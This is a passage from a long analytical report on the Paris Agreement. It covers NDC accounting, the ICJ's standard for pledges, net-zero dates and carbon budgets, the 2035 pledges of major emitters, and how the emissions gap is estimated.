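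Many developing countries make a modest unconditional promise and a larger one that is conditional on foreign money or technology. A poor country that pays high interest on its loans can use the larger figure to show donors what their money would achieve. But if it promises to cut emissions by 10% alone and 40% with support, and does not say how much support it needs, nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. The government can then advertise the 40% cut while being accountable only for the 10%. Rich countries also benefit from the vagueness, because none of them has to fund any particular pledge.

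**Traded credits.** A country can pay for emission cuts abroad, where they may be cheaper, and count them toward its own NDC. To prevent both countries from claiming the same cut, the seller adds the tons it sold to its reported emissions and the buyer subtracts them. The seller has to add them even if the cut came from a sector outside its NDC.

The bookkeeping is harder with single-year targets. A country with a 2035 target might sell 10 million tons of credits a year from 2031 to 2034 and none in 2035. If it had to adjust only its 2035 figure, it would add nothing back. UNFCCC (2022) lists two methods for such cases. The seller can average its sales over the five years and add 8 million tons in 2035, or it can set out an emissions path for the whole period and adjust for sales every year. Averaging still undercounts emissions if the buyer has a multi-year target, because the buyer can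 subtract all 40 million tons while the seller adds back only 8 million.

Correct bookkeeping also doesn't stop countries from selling credits against loose targets. A country that expects to emit 90 million tons and promises to stay under 100 million can sell credits for 10 million tons and still keep its promise. If the projects behind those credits would have gone ahead anyway, the buyer emits more without any additional cut elsewhere to offset it.

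### The Court's standard for content

Several states argued before the International Court of Justice that each government alone decides what its NDC contains. The Court accepted that Article 4.2 does not prescribe any content, but said that it does not give states complete freedom. Under Article 4.3, each new NDC "will represent a progression" beyond the last and reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The Court interpreted "will" as prescriptive. Pledges must therefore become more demanding over time, and filing one as a formality is not enough.

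The Agreement does not define "highest possible ambition", so the Court interpreted the phrase using Article 3, which calls for ambitious efforts aimed at achieving the treaty's purpose. It concluded that every NDC must be "capable of making an adequate contribution" to the temperature goal, which it takes to be 1.5°C. It also argued that the rules on information and accounting would be meaningless if governments could pledge whatever they liked. This last argument is weak, since negotiators wanted those rules largely because governments would be choosing their own pledges.

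A government must also prepare its NDC with due diligence. The Court called the standard "stringent" because of the seriousness of the threat, and said each party has to "do its utmost" to put forward its highest possible ambition. How much this requires of a country depends on its historical emissions, level of development and circumstances. Rajamani notes that in 2024 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea had already set a stringent standard of diligence for marine pollution from greenhouse gases.

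The Court added that all NDCs, taken together, must be capable of achieving the goal. This requirement is difficult to apply to one country. If the pledges for 2035 allow twice the emissions of a 1.5°C path, some of them must be inadequate, but the Court did not set national shares that would show which ones, so every government can blame the others. The progression test is easier to use because a country that lowers its target fails it, and no one has to calculate a fair share. A government can still make the comparison harder by changing the form of its pledge, for example from a cap in tons to an intensity target.

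### "Shall", "will" and who checks

Rajamani was counsel for Vanuatu, the Pacific island state that led the campaign for the opinion, and she welcomes much of it. But she objects that the Court treated "will" in Article 4.3 as if it meant "shall". Eleven of the 19 paragraphs in Article 4 use "shall" for binding duties, while others use "should" or "may" for weaker provisions, and the negotiators chose these words deliberately. Outside Article 4.3, "will" appears twice, in predictions that emissions "will take longer" to peak in developing countries and that support "will allow for higher ambition". She interprets Article 4.3 as a prediction that carries a strong expectation but not a legal duty.

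Rajamani also questions how the Court made an NDC's content relevant to compliance. The Court first considered the 1992 Convention, which requires developed countries to adopt climate policies, and held that those policies must be able to achieve the required goal. It then extended this reasoning to NDCs, which she calls "a bit more of a stretch". The Convention's duty is about the substance of policies, while the first sentence of Article 4.2 is about submitting a document.

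The Court argues that no provision of the treaty can be read in isolation, so it interpreted Article 4.3 in light of the Agreement's purpose and the general duty to prevent environmental harm, which it says applies when states set their NDCs. Rajamani finds this part of the reasoning robust, and had argued for a similar approach before the ruling. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland would have gone further, requiring NDCs to address all fossil fuel production, licensing and subsidies. Rajamani probably has the better reading of "will", but if the general duty applies as the Court says, governments must meet a standard of diligence whichever verb the negotiators chose.

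Rajamani's objection about review is harder to answer, because no body under the Agreement may check whether a country's NDC meets the Court's standard. Technical experts examine whether a party's reports are clear and consistent, but the rules forbid them to review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of its NDC. Other governments may discuss how well a party is carrying out its pledge, but not whether the pledge is ambitious enough. The compliance committee may not address the content of NDCs, and the global stocktake covers only collective progress. Rajamani concludes that the opinion widens the gap between what the law requires and what the treaty's institutions can deliver.

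Defenders of the ruling can reply that judges elsewhere can do what these bodies cannot, and can point to the Hague court's decision against the Netherlands. The International Court of Justice also held that states owe their climate obligations to the international community as a whole, so in principle even a state that has suffered no injury can complain of a breach. But one state can sue another at the Court only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. In practice, national courts will probably do most of the reviewing of NDCs, and governments that do not answer to independent judges will largely escape it.

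### A decade of talks on "features"

Governments could settle much of this themselves by agreeing on the features of an NDC, the characteristics every pledge must have. They could require, for instance, a target in tons or coverage of all greenhouse gases. Information rules, by contrast, only require a government to describe whatever kind of pledge it has chosen.

When the parties adopted the Agreement in 2015, they agreed to keep working on the features of national pledges, and they have been postponing a decision since. In the talks that led to decision 4/CMA.1, they negotiated features, information and accounting under a single UNFCCC agenda item, *Further guidance in relation to the mitigation section of decision 1/CP.21*. In 2018 they agreed on detailed rules for information and accounting. On features, they noted only that the Agreement already outlines them, and postponed further discussion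 until 2024. In Baku that year, they postponed it again, to 2026.

Chatterjee (2026) reports in *Parties clash over 'features' of nationally determined contributions* that at COP31 in Antalya, the European Union, Britain, Canada and several other developed countries wanted future NDCs to be quantifiable and comparable. China, India, Egypt, and the African and Arab groups opposed new guidance. The dispute did not simply divide rich countries from poor ones, because the small island states and the least developed countries, which have contributed little to warming, also wanted quantifiable and comparable NDCs.

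China, speaking for the Like-minded Developing Countries group, said that comparing NDCs would be "intrusive" and that the talks should not be used to teach parties how to write them. It dismissed calls to cite the International Court of Justice's opinion, which it said went far beyond the Paris Agreement. The opponents also insisted that NDCs are about more than emissions. Decision 4/CMA.1 allows a government to include other matters in its NDC, such as plans for adapting to a warmer climate, and the African Group argued that the primary features of NDCs are those concerning finance and other support.

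Egypt made the most substantial objection, which was that nobody has defined a 1.5°C-aligned NDC and that a definition would require working out each party's fair share from its historical responsibility. That is correct, and the developed countries asking for alignment have not proposed a formula for fair shares. But the objection does not apply to a rule that every NDC must state its expected emissions in tons, because each government could still choose the number. Almost all parties already had numerical targets by 2023, so their resistance to such a modest rule probably has more to do with what might follow it. Egypt also warned that parties could adopt the most complicated features and "still have no ambition". That is true, but outsiders would find the lack of ambition easier to see.

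After four rounds of informal talks, the two officials who led them, from South Korea and Britain, proposed continuing at the next yearly session. Several developing countries refused because they wanted to close the subject in Antalya, while developed countries wanted to resume in June 2027. Because governments did not reach consensus, a procedural rule automatically placed the item on the next session's agenda, according to Chatterjee and Kung. Even if governments agree on features of NDCs in 2027, the next regular round that could follow the new guidance is due in 2030.

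## Net-zero dates as a step between limit and pledge

Governments have refused a formula for sharing the carbon budget, but most have named a year by which they intend to reach net zero, meaning they would remove as much from the air as they emit. Some of these targets cover only CO2, while others cover all greenhouse gases. Drawing a line from a country's present emissions down to net zero in its chosen year gives a rough emissions level for 2035, the target year of the latest NDCs. A net-zero date can therefore loosely connect the temperature limit to a pledge.

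### The balance in Article 4.1

Under Article 4.1 of the Paris Agreement, parties aim, "on the basis of equity", to make "anthropogenic emissions by sources and removals by sinks of greenhouse gases" balance at some point between 2050 and 2100. A sink is anything that takes a gas out of the air, such as a growing forest. The aim applies to the world as a whole, and no article sets a net-zero year for any individual country.

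McMahon, in *Inside The Paris Agreement*, calls the phrase wordier than those in earlier drafts. He quotes the physicist Myles Allen, who said soon after the conference that the phrase would require net CO2 emissions to fall, "in effect, to zero". But the text does not specify which quantity has to balance. Oxford Martin School's *Interpreting ‘greenhouse gas balance’ in the Paris Agreement* lists several candidates, including the total in CO2 equivalent and the extra heat the gases trap. Most governments and analysts use CO2 equivalent over 100 years.

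Reaching net-zero CO2 roughly stops the warming from CO2, because that warming depends on the total ever emitted and the total has stopped growing. Net-zero greenhouse gases is a harder target. Suppose a country's farms still emit methane and nitrous oxide that nobody knows how to eliminate, equivalent to 8 million tons of CO2 a year. The country reaches net-zero CO2 when its CO2 emissions and removals match. To reach net zero for all gases, it has to remove another 8 million tons of CO2 every year. If the whole world reached net zero for all gases, temperatures would slowly fall.

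Net zero for CO2 comes decades before net zero for all greenhouse gases. According to a UNEP summary reposted by Desdemona Despair, CO2 reaches net zero in 2050 (range 2046–2058) in UNEP's lowest remaining pathway, and temperatures peak at about the same time. Climate Action Tracker puts net zero for all greenhouse gases in the 2070s at the latest. *An emission pathway classification reflecting the Paris Agreement* proposes testing pathways against Article 4.1 as well as the temperature goal, because IPCC reports have sorted them mainly by temperature. A pathway could stay under 2°C and still fail Article 4.1 if it never reached net zero for all greenhouse gases.

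### From a budget to a date

If emissions fall in a straight line from E tons a year to zero over T years, their graph is a triangle, and its area is the total emitted. Setting that total equal to the remaining budget gives the date:

E × T ÷ 2 = budget, so T = 2 × budget ÷ E

The CO2 budget for an even chance of staying below 1.7°C is 500 billion tons from the start of 2026, and the world emits about 42 billion tons a year. If emissions fall in a straight line, they have to reach net zero in 2 × 500 ÷ 42, or about 24 years, which is late 2049. The table repeats the calculation for other limits.

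| Limit | Budget (billion tons) | Years to zero | Net-zero CO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, 50% chance | 130 | 6 | Early 2032 |
| 1.7°C, 50% chance | 500 | 24 | Late 2049 |
| 2°C, 90% chance | 600 | 29 | Mid-2054 |
| 2°C, 67% chance | 860 | 41 | End of 2066 |

A worldwide net-zero date of 2050 therefore fits a limit of about 1.7°C. Even the IPCC's larger estimate of the carbon budget for 1.5°C, 500 billion tons from the start of 2020, implied net zero around 2043. Governments that called 2050 a 1.5°C date were relying on faster early cuts or on removals later.

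Each year of delay in cutting emissions moves the net-zero date a year earlier. If emissions stay level until 2031, only 290 billion tons of the 1.7°C budget will remain. Emissions could then fall in a straight line for 14 years, reaching net zero in late 2044. Even without delay, cutting the same number of tons each year means cutting a growing percentage of the remaining emissions. The annual cuts in Climate Action Tracker's pathways rise similarly, from about 4% through 2030 to 7% in the early 2030s and 9% from 2035 to 2050.

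### The same year with different totals

Suppose three countries each emit 100 million tons a year at the start of 2026. All three promise net zero by the end of 2050 and keep the promise.

| Path | Yearly rate at the end of 2035 (million tons) | Total, 2026–2050 (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| Halves in five years, then falls steadily | 38 | 875 |
| Falls steadily throughout | 60 | 1,250 |
| Stays level for 15 years, then falls steadily | 100 | 2,000 |

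Although their net-zero promises are identical, the country that cuts emissions slowest emits more than twice as much as the one that cuts fastest. Their 2035 targets would show this difference.

A country that cuts its emissions in a straight line to net zero at the end of 2050 has to cut them by 40% in the ten years to the end of 2035. The cut is 29% for a 2060 target and 22% for a 2070 target. Carbon Brief reports UNEP's finding that the new NDCs, if governments carry them out in full, would lower global emissions by only 11–15% between 2025 and 2035.

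That is too little to put the pledges, taken together, on course for the net-zero dates. Net-zero pledges cover about 70% of global emissions, according to IISD's *New NDCs narrow emissions gap but gap remains large*. If every country with such a pledge had chosen 2070 and was cutting emissions in a straight line to reach it, while emissions elsewhere stayed level, the world's total would still fall by about 16% by 2035. Since most large emitters have chosen earlier dates, many 2035 pledges must allow more emissions than a straight line to net zero would. This test is harsh on countries such as India, whose emissions per person are low and still rising. But a country that peaks later has to cut faster afterwards to reach net zero on time.

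### A common date is grandfathering

If every country cut its emissions in a straight line to net zero in the same year, each would keep its current share of emissions, which is known as grandfathering. In the invented world of countries A, B and C, all three would reach net zero after 20 years. Under equal shares per person, A would have to reach net zero in less than seven years, while C would have 71 years.

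The same method gives rough dates for real economies. The table bases them on each economy's equal per-person share of two budgets and rounds them to the nearest five years. The announced dates are from GlobeChart's *Net-Zero Pledges*, an unsigned data page, except for the United States, which no longer has a target.

| | Equal shares, 1.7°C (50% chance) | Equal shares, 2°C (67% chance) | Announced date |
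|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2035 | 2040 | None |
| European Union | 2045 | 2060 | 2050 |
| China | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 |
| India | 2080 | After 2100 | 2070 |

India's date is far off, but still earlier than equal shares would require under either limit. China's is at least ten years too late. The European Union's date is early enough for 2°C but not for 1.7°C. If past emissions counted, the United States and the European Union would have had to reach net zero already. So a later date is not necessarily a weaker promise, and Article 4.1's reference to equity supports giving poorer countries more time.

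### Who has a target, and in what form

No country's net-zero pledge counted toward global coverage in 2015. By November 2026, 137 of 198 countries and territories had a target, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026), which also covers regions and companies. The setting of new targets has stalled, but 92% of all the entities it tracks kept the same or a similar status over the past year, despite a political backlash that was strongest in the United States.

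The legal standing of these targets varies widely. ECIU's *Net Zero Scorecard* (2026), from a British research group, sorts countries this way:

| Standing of the target | Countries |
|---|---|
| In law | 35 |
| In a policy document | 63 |
| Declared or pledged | 16 |
| Proposed or under discussion | 21 |

The number of countries with a net-zero target in law rises to 50 if it includes all the EU members covered by the European Climate Law. That law requires the Union as a whole to reach net zero by 2050, but does not require each member to do so separately. Members must take the necessary measures, taking into account fairness among them. Almost half the countries on the scorecard have their target only in a policy document, which a new government can usually replace without a vote in parliament.

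Fewer countries have a long-term plan for cutting emissions than have a net-zero date. According to a draft of the failed Antalya pact, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), 167 parties had new NDCs but only 81 had a long-term strategy for low emissions. The targets also differ in whether they cover all greenhouse gases or only CO2, count international flights, and accept carbon offsets, as Our World in Data's *Status of net-zero carbon emissions targets* (2026) explains.

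### Grading the promises

In *Credibility gap in net-zero climate targets leaves world at high risk* (2023), Rogelj, Fransen and colleagues estimated how much warming to expect if governments keep only their more believable promises. They rated their confidence in each target as higher, lower or much lower, based on whether it is legally binding, whether a credible plan backs it, and whether current policies already put emissions on a downward path over the next decade.

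About 90% of the targets received one of the two weaker ratings. Only 12 of the 35 were legally binding, according to edie's *Researchers have little confidence that national net zero targets will be met*. The European Union passed all three tests. Insurance Journal's *Most Nations Aiming for Net-Zero Fail to Meet Targets, Study Shows* (2023) reports that China and the United States received the middle rating and lists India, Brazil and Australia among the laggards.

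Rogelj and colleagues then added the targets to current policies in order of confidence and projected the warming.

| What governments carry out | Median warming |
|---|---|
| Current policies only | 2.6°C in 2100 |
| Also the higher-confidence net-zero targets | 2.4°C in 2100 |
| Also the lower-confidence ones | 2.0°C in 2100 |
| Also the much-lower-confidence ones | 1.9°C in 2100 |
| All net-zero targets and all NDCs | 1.7°C at the peak |

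These are medians, so warming could exceed them. If governments met only the higher-confidence targets, there would be a one-in-ten chance of 3.2°C. The largest step in the table, 0.4°C, comes from the group that included China and the United States, and the United States has since abandoned its target.

The third test disadvantages poorer countries. A government with a 2070 net-zero date can reasonably expect emissions to rise for some years, but a rise lowers its rating just as it would for a rich country that had done nothing. The ratings are better evidence of whether current policy supports a target than of whether the government sincerely intends to meet it.

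Analysts still see credibility as the main problem, and the 2026 stocktake ranks it as a bigger concern than the number of targets. Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) lists its criteria, including near-term targets, openness about carbon credits, coverage of all emissions and regular progress reports. These help outsiders see early whether a country is off track for net zero.

### Half a degree of promises

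Climate Action Tracker's November 2026 projections show how much now depends on these targets.

| What governments carry out | Warming in 2100 |
|---|---|
| Current policies | 2.7°C |
| 2030 and 2035 targets | 2.6°C |
| Those targets and binding long-term targets | 2.1°C |
| Everything announced | 1.9°C |

The 2030 and 2035 targets lower projected warming by only 0.1°C, while the binding long-term targets lower it by another 0.5°C. Each 1,000 billion tons of CO2 causes 0.45°C of warming, so, ignoring other gases, half a degree corresponds to about 1,100 billion tons, or 26 years of present emissions. Most of the reduction behind the 2.1°C figure therefore comes from cuts that governments have promised for after 2035.

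A single government's withdrawal can noticeably raise projected warming. The tracker found that removing the United States' NDC and net-zero target added 0.06–0.07°C to the projection for 2100. Binding targets also offer only limited reassurance. Rogelj and colleagues projected 2.4°C when they counted only the higher-confidence targets. Their models and data were older, but much of the difference from 2.1°C is probably because they also asked for a plan and falling emissions.

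### Distant dates, removals and offsets

Critics of net-zero targets point out that the politicians who promise zero in 2050 will have left office long before then. The target lets them take credit now and leave the expensive cuts to their successors. The weak 2035 pledges support this criticism.

A "net" target also leaves open how much a country will go on emitting. One country can reach net zero by emitting and removing 5 million tons, and another by emitting and removing 60 million. If the removals fail, the second does twelve times as much damage. Allen (2022) argues in *Net Zero* that for the balance to last, removals have to match emissions in the lifetime of the gas and the origin of the carbon. Carbon from coal had been underground for millions of years, so storing CO2 permanently underground would be a much better match than storing the same amount in trees, which may burn in 30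 years.

Countries also cannot all rely on offsets bought abroad to reach net zero. At worldwide net zero, a country can sell removals only if it removes more than it emits. If every government plans to buy its last 10% of cuts from another country, none will have any to sell, even if their accounting is accurate.

Rogelj and colleagues defend the targets even though they rate most of them poorly. They argue that targets naturally come before policies, since promising something certain to happen would add no ambition. A target in law can also outlast a change of government and give ministries a common aim. This defense is fair for a country that has just set its target, but it weakens with every NDC that stays above the line.

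Courts can also use a net-zero date. The European Court of Human Rights and the Hague District Court have already required binding interim targets. Once a government has chosen a net-zero date, a judge can check whether its 2035 target is consistent with that date without first deciding the country's fair share of the carbon budget. But this gives a government that fears such a case a reason to choose a later date or keep its target out of the law.

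## The 2035 round of national pledges

The NDCs with targets for 2035 are the third round of pledges, after those of 2015 and 2020–2021. Most parties filed late, but 167 had submitted a new pledge by 18 November 2026.

### What the 2023 stocktake requested

The stocktake ended in Dubai with a decision that encouraged parties to set 2035 targets in line with 1.5°C, covering all greenhouse gases and sectors. It also asked them to strengthen their 2030 targets because the existing ones were too weak in total, as Climate Action Tracker's *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* recounts. But the same decision reaffirmed that each country determines its own pledge.

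Almost all governments ignored the request about 2030. Carbon Brief reported that by September 2025 only 13 countries, with less than 1% of global emissions, had updated their 2030 targets, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its own.

### Who filed, and when

Parties agreed in 2015 to submit their pledges 9–12 months before the CMA session that would consider them. COP30 was due to open in Belém, Brazil, on 10 November 2025, so the deadline was 10 February. Only 13 countries met it, according to IIED's *Only 13 countries submitted 2035 climate targets on time* (2025). They included Brazil, the United Kingdom, Switzerland, New Zealand and the United States, whose pledge the Biden administration had filed before leaving office.

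By 19 June the count had risen to 22 countries, which together produced 19% of global emissions, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Mid-year check on 2035 climate plans* (2025). The UN pressed governments to bring pledges to a climate summit in New York in September, where President Xi Jinping announced China's target. The European Union's members could not agree on a number in time, so the EU offered a statement of intent with a range. WRI's *UN Report Finds Country Climate Commitments Falling Short* (2025) reports that at the end of September, countries that together produced 64% of global emissions still had not formally filed pledges.

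Another 49 parties filed over the next six weeks, including China, the European Union, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. This brought the total to 113 parties, accounting for 69% of 2019 emissions, according to the UNFCCC's *Nationally Determined Contributions Synthesis Report* (2025). The secretariat sent governments this count on 10 November, the day the conference opened, although the early deadline was meant to give them months to study the pledges' combined effect.

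India was then the largest emitter without a new pledge. Its cabinet approved one for submission to the UN on 25 March 2026, more than 13 months after the deadline (Mongabay India, 2026). By August, 154 countries with 71% of global emissions had filed, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The share had hardly risen since November, mainly because the UN no longer counted the United States. In November, the UNFCCC counted 167 parties with new pledges, which leaves fewer than 30 without one.

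### The targets

The table lists the main targets of 12 large emitters, as their governments stated them.

| | Target for 2035 | Coverage | Net-zero year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 7–10% below peak | All gases, whole economy | Before 2060 |
| European Union | 66.25–72.5% below 1990 | All gases, whole economy | 2050 |
| India | 47% below 2005, per unit of GDP | No limit on total emissions | 2070 |
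| Russia | 33–35% below 1990 | All gases, whole economy | 2060 |
| Indonesia | About 1.26–1.49 billion tons of CO2e | Whole economy | 2060 |
| Brazil | 59–67% below 2005 | All gases, whole economy | 2050 |
| Japan | 60% below 2013 | All gases, whole economy | 2050 |
| Canada | 45–50% below 2005 | All gases, whole economy | 2050 |
| Turkey | About 643 million tons of CO2e | Whole economy | 2053 |
| Australia | 62–70% below 2005 | All gases, whole economy | 2050 |
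| United Kingdom | 81% below 1990 | All gases, without international flights and shipping | 2050 |
| United States (abandoned) | 61–66% below 2005 | All gases, whole economy | None |

China, Brazil and the developed countries other than Russia attach no conditions to these figures. Russia makes its target subject to "balanced" economic development, which would excuse almost any result. Indonesia expects foreign finance to pay for part of its plan.

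The European Union's range for 2035 comes from two straight lines that start at its 2030 target, a 55% cut. The line to net zero in 2050 passes through 66.25% in 2035, and the line to a 90% cut in 2040 passes through 72.5%. Members that disagreed about the 2040 target could therefore accept the same pledge.

According to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves India’s Nationally Determined Contribution (2031-2035)*, India also promises that non-fossil sources will make up 60% of its power capacity and that its forests and trees will have absorbed an extra 3.5–4 billion tons of CO2e since 2005. China also promises 3,600 gigawatts of wind and solar capacity, more than six times its 2020 level.

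### The same targets from 2019

Six of these targets are easier to compare when they are all measured against 2019, the base year the UN uses for its totals. The conversions below are approximate because they use rounded figures from national inventories and assume that China's emissions peaked in 2025 at about 13% above their 2019 level.

| | Change from the country's own base | Change from 2019 |
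|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −81% | About −65% |
| European Union | −66% to −73% | About −54% to −62% |
| United States (abandoned) | −61% to −66% | About −55% to −61% |
| Japan | −60% | About −53% |
| Russia | −33% to −35% | About +30% |
| China | −7% to −10% | About +2% to +5% |

Russia and China change places. Russia's emissions fell by about half after the Soviet economy collapsed, so a 35% cut from 1990 allows them to rise. The European Union's pledge is no longer ahead of the abandoned American one, and the gap between Britain and Japan shrinks from 21 percentage points to 12.

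A 2019 base has its own bias, because it leaves out the large cuts Britain and the European Union made before that year. It is more useful for judging what governments promise to do next than their whole record.

India's target is set per unit of GDP, so converting it into tons requires a forecast of economic growth. If India's economy grew by 6% a year from 2005 to 2035, it would end up 5.7 times as large. With emissions per unit of GDP 47% lower, total emissions would be about three times their 2005 level.

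### Are the new targets a step forward?

The International Court of Justice's test is whether a pledge goes further than the last. It is also useful to check whether the new target is stricter than what existing policies would deliver anyway.

**China.** The new pledge clearly improves on the form of earlier ones by setting China's first absolute emissions target, which covers all greenhouse gases. China had previously promised to cut CO2 per unit of GDP by over 65% from 2005 and to reach peak CO2 emissions before 2030, but neither promise capped emissions at a given level. The new target is a percentage cut from peak emissions, and China has not said how high the peak is. If emissions rose to a new record before 2030, the same percentage cut would allow more emissions in 2035.

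The target may also require little beyond current policy. China emits about 15 billion tons of CO2e a year, so a cut of 7–10% is roughly 1–1.5 billion tons. According to Carbon Brief, UNEP projected in 2025 that existing policies would lower Chinese emissions by 0.3–1.4 billion tons by 2030. At the upper end of that range, China would nearly achieve the 10% cut five years early, while at the lower end most of the cut would remain. The wind and solar target is easier to judge. China added about 360 gigawatts in 2024, and it could reach 3,600 gigawatts by building at little more than half that pace.

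**India.** The target for cutting emissions per unit of GDP rises from 45% in 2030 to 47% in 2035, so it passes the first comparison by two percentage points. It almost certainly fails the second. According to the Indian government, emissions per unit of GDP fell by 36% between 2005 and 2020, or about 2.9% a year. Meeting the new target requires a fall of only about 1.2% a year from 2020 to 2035. If the earlier pace continued, the cut would reach 59% by 2035.

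India's other targets look similar. Non-fossil sources already made up 52.57% of power capacity in February 2026, and Climate Action Tracker's *India already on track to meet new 2035 target* projects that the share will reach 60% by 2030 or sooner under existing policies. Capacity is a poor guide to emissions, because solar panels produce nothing at night and coal plants fill much of the gap. India's forests and trees had absorbed an extra 2.29 billion tons by 2021. At that rate the total would be about 4.3 billion tons in 2035, above the top of the new range.

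India can correctly answer that its emissions per person are low and that it has done more than it promised. Those facts support giving India more room to emit, but these targets are still a poor guide to what it will do, because it could slow its progress considerably and still meet them.

New Zealand pledged to cut emissions by 50% from 2005 levels by 2030, and by 51–55% by 2035. The bottom of the new range is only one percentage point stricter, with five more years to reach it. Canada's target rose from 40–45% for 2030 to 45–50% for 2035, so reaching the top of its 2030 range would already meet the bottom of its 2035 range.

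Canada and New Zealand, unlike India, have targets that their policies are unlikely to meet. New Zealand was counting on credits from abroad to meet even its 2030 target, and UNEP expected Canada to fall short of its pledge. Climate Action Tracker names both among the countries rolling back climate policy "at a staggering level". Weakening its policies makes any country's target look more demanding by comparison, so the gap between target and policy is not a sign of ambition.

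UNEP projected that Turkey and Russia, by contrast, would emit less than their pledges allow. Turkey's new limit of 643 million tons is lower than its 2030 limit of about 695 million, but higher than what the country emitted in the early 2020s.

### The second US withdrawal

President Trump ordered the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and the UN received formal notice a week later. Under Article 28, a withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice, so the US left on 27 January 2026. Congress did not vote, because President Obama had joined the Agreement in 2016 on his own authority.

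The first US withdrawal took much longer because Article 28 also bars a country from giving notice during its first three years as a party. The exit Trump announced in 2017 took effect only in November 2020. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021, about three and a half months later.

The Biden administration filed the US pledge for 2035 in December 2024, after Trump won the election. Officials presented it as a goal that states, cities and companies could pursue without the federal government. The pledge still formally counted during 2025, and UNEP included it in that year's projections even though the new administration was dismantling the policies behind it. The UN's 2026 synthesis left it out.

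Rejoining the Paris Agreement could be harder for the United States this time because it is also leaving the 1992 Convention, and only parties to the Convention can join the Agreement. The Senate approved the Convention in 1992, but lawyers disagree over whether a future president could rejoin it under that approval or would need a new Senate vote.

No other country had left the Agreement when the American exit took effect. President Javier Milei had considered withdrawing Argentina but had not done so. The exit left the United States outside the Agreement along with Iran, Libya and Yemen, which had never ratified it. At least 54 more parties filed new pledges between November 2025 and November 2026, so the withdrawal did not stop other governments from taking part. It may still have made weak pledges easier to defend, since a government could point out that the largest historical emitter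 had promised nothing. The rollbacks in Canada and New Zealand are consistent with this but don't prove it, because both countries also had domestic reasons.

### Why governments promised so little

UNEP cites the geopolitical situation, according to Carbon Brief. In Europe, the war in Ukraine, a weak economy and a political shift to the right made it hard for the EU's 27 governments to agree. Climate Action Tracker blames governments' continued support for the fossil fuel industry.

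India's government says it weighed energy security and development alongside the stocktake's findings and the need for greater ambition. CarbonCopy's *India Announces NDC 3.0, Focuses on Emission Cut and Clean Energy* (2026) notes that the government approved the pledge while a conflict in West Asia was disrupting fuel supplies. Such a shock can push a country toward its own coal or toward its own wind and solar power. Climate Action Tracker sees the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the Gulf's oil and gas, as a reason to choose wind and solar. But countries with more than two-thirds of global emissions had filed pledges by November 2025, so the disruption in 2026 explains little about the round as a whole.

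Many developing countries cite a lack of money. The draft Antalya pact put the cost of the needs listed in their pledges at $455–584 billion a year until 2030. At the conference, many of them criticized the lack of progress on finance, according to Carbon Brief. Lack of money is a good explanation for conditional or modest targets in poor countries, but it doesn't explain why Canada, New Zealand or Russia promised so little. Nor does it explain China's pledge, since China can finance its own power stations.

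Trade disputes added to the mistrust. China and India object to the European Union's carbon border charge, a levy on imports such as steel and cement based on the emissions from making them. They say it shifts the cost of climate policy onto poorer exporters. But it also gives exporters a reason to cut emissions, and neither government has shown that it would have pledged more without the charge.

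For China and India, caution probably explains more than any of these. The Indian government says it met its two main 2015 targets 11 and 9 years early, and offers this as proof that its promises are reliable. A government that values this record has good reason to promise less than it expects to achieve. The Paris Agreement does little to discourage this, because other countries can see whether a party met its target much more easily than whether the target was hard to meet.

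## Adding up the pledges and measuring the gap

Governments wrote their 2035 pledges in different units, against different base years and with different conditions, so nobody can simply add them together. Each year, several organizations convert the pledges into a total for world emissions and compare it with a path that fits the temperature goal. The difference in a given year is the emissions gap. The best-known estimate comes from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), which in October 2026 put the 2035 gap at 16 billion tons of CO2e, slightly more than China now emits in a year.

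### From pledges to a world total

Analysts first choose a cut-off date, after which they ignore new pledges. UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025) covered the 64 parties that had filed by the end of September 2025. Their pledges would cut the group's emissions by 17% between 2019 and 2035. But the group produced only about 30% of world emissions, and the UN climate secretariat, which writes these reports, warned against drawing global conclusions from it. Six weeks later, UNFCCC could count 113 parties, and the cut for this larger group was 12%, because the governments that filed later had promised proportionally smaller cuts.

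Analysts must next convert every pledge into tons of CO2e, normally with the 100-year factors, and choose a base year. They must also decide whether to count forests and other land use. In the secretariat's November 2025 estimate, this choice made little difference to world emissions in 2035, which were 48.9 billion tons with land use and 49.4 billion without it, but it changed the cut from 2019 levels from 12% to 7%.

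Those percentages imply that land use emitted about 2.5 billion tons in 2019 and would absorb about 0.5 billion in 2035. This change of 3 billion tons is nearly half of the total cut of about 6.7 billion, so much of the promised progress depends on forests.

Because some pledges are conditional, the total is a range. The 113 parties would emit 32.7 billion tons in 2035 if they met only their unconditional targets, and 31.4 billion if they also received the support they asked for and met their conditional targets. Targets per unit of GDP, such as India's, add more uncertainty because the emissions they allow depend on economic growth.

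Analysts then estimate 2035 emissions for countries that have no pledge for that year. The secretariat tried two assumptions, that each country's emissions stay constant after its last target or that they move toward its long-term target, and got similar results. It also added emissions that no NDC covers, including those from international flights and shipping.

Some countries are already on course to emit less than their pledges allow. Suppose one country pledges to stay under 100 million tons and is heading for 80 million, while another pledges to stay under 60 million and is heading for 75 million. Their pledges add up to 160 million tons, more than the 155 million they are heading for. To avoid this, Climate Action Tracker replaces any target weaker than current policy with the policy projection. The two countries' total is then 80 plus 60, or 140 million tons.

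The rule gives a better forecast but hides weak pledges, since the total would still be 140 million even if the first country had promised 200 million. The secretariat's estimates use the emissions that the pledges imply, so they are a better record of what governments have promised. The difference matters because weak pledges are common. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who helped write the UNEP report, notes that countries on track to meet their pledges have typically set targets much weaker than current trends.

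### From tons to degrees

To project warming in 2100 from an estimate of emissions in 2035, analysts have to assume what governments will do after their pledges end, because most of the century's emissions come after 2035. In its projection for the pledges, UNEP assumes that governments deliver them and that "similar efforts continue", as Rogelj puts it in IIASA's *New UN report lays out emissions cuts needed for return to 1.5°C* (2026). IIASA, a research institute near Vienna, led the project that supplied UNEP's emissions scenarios.

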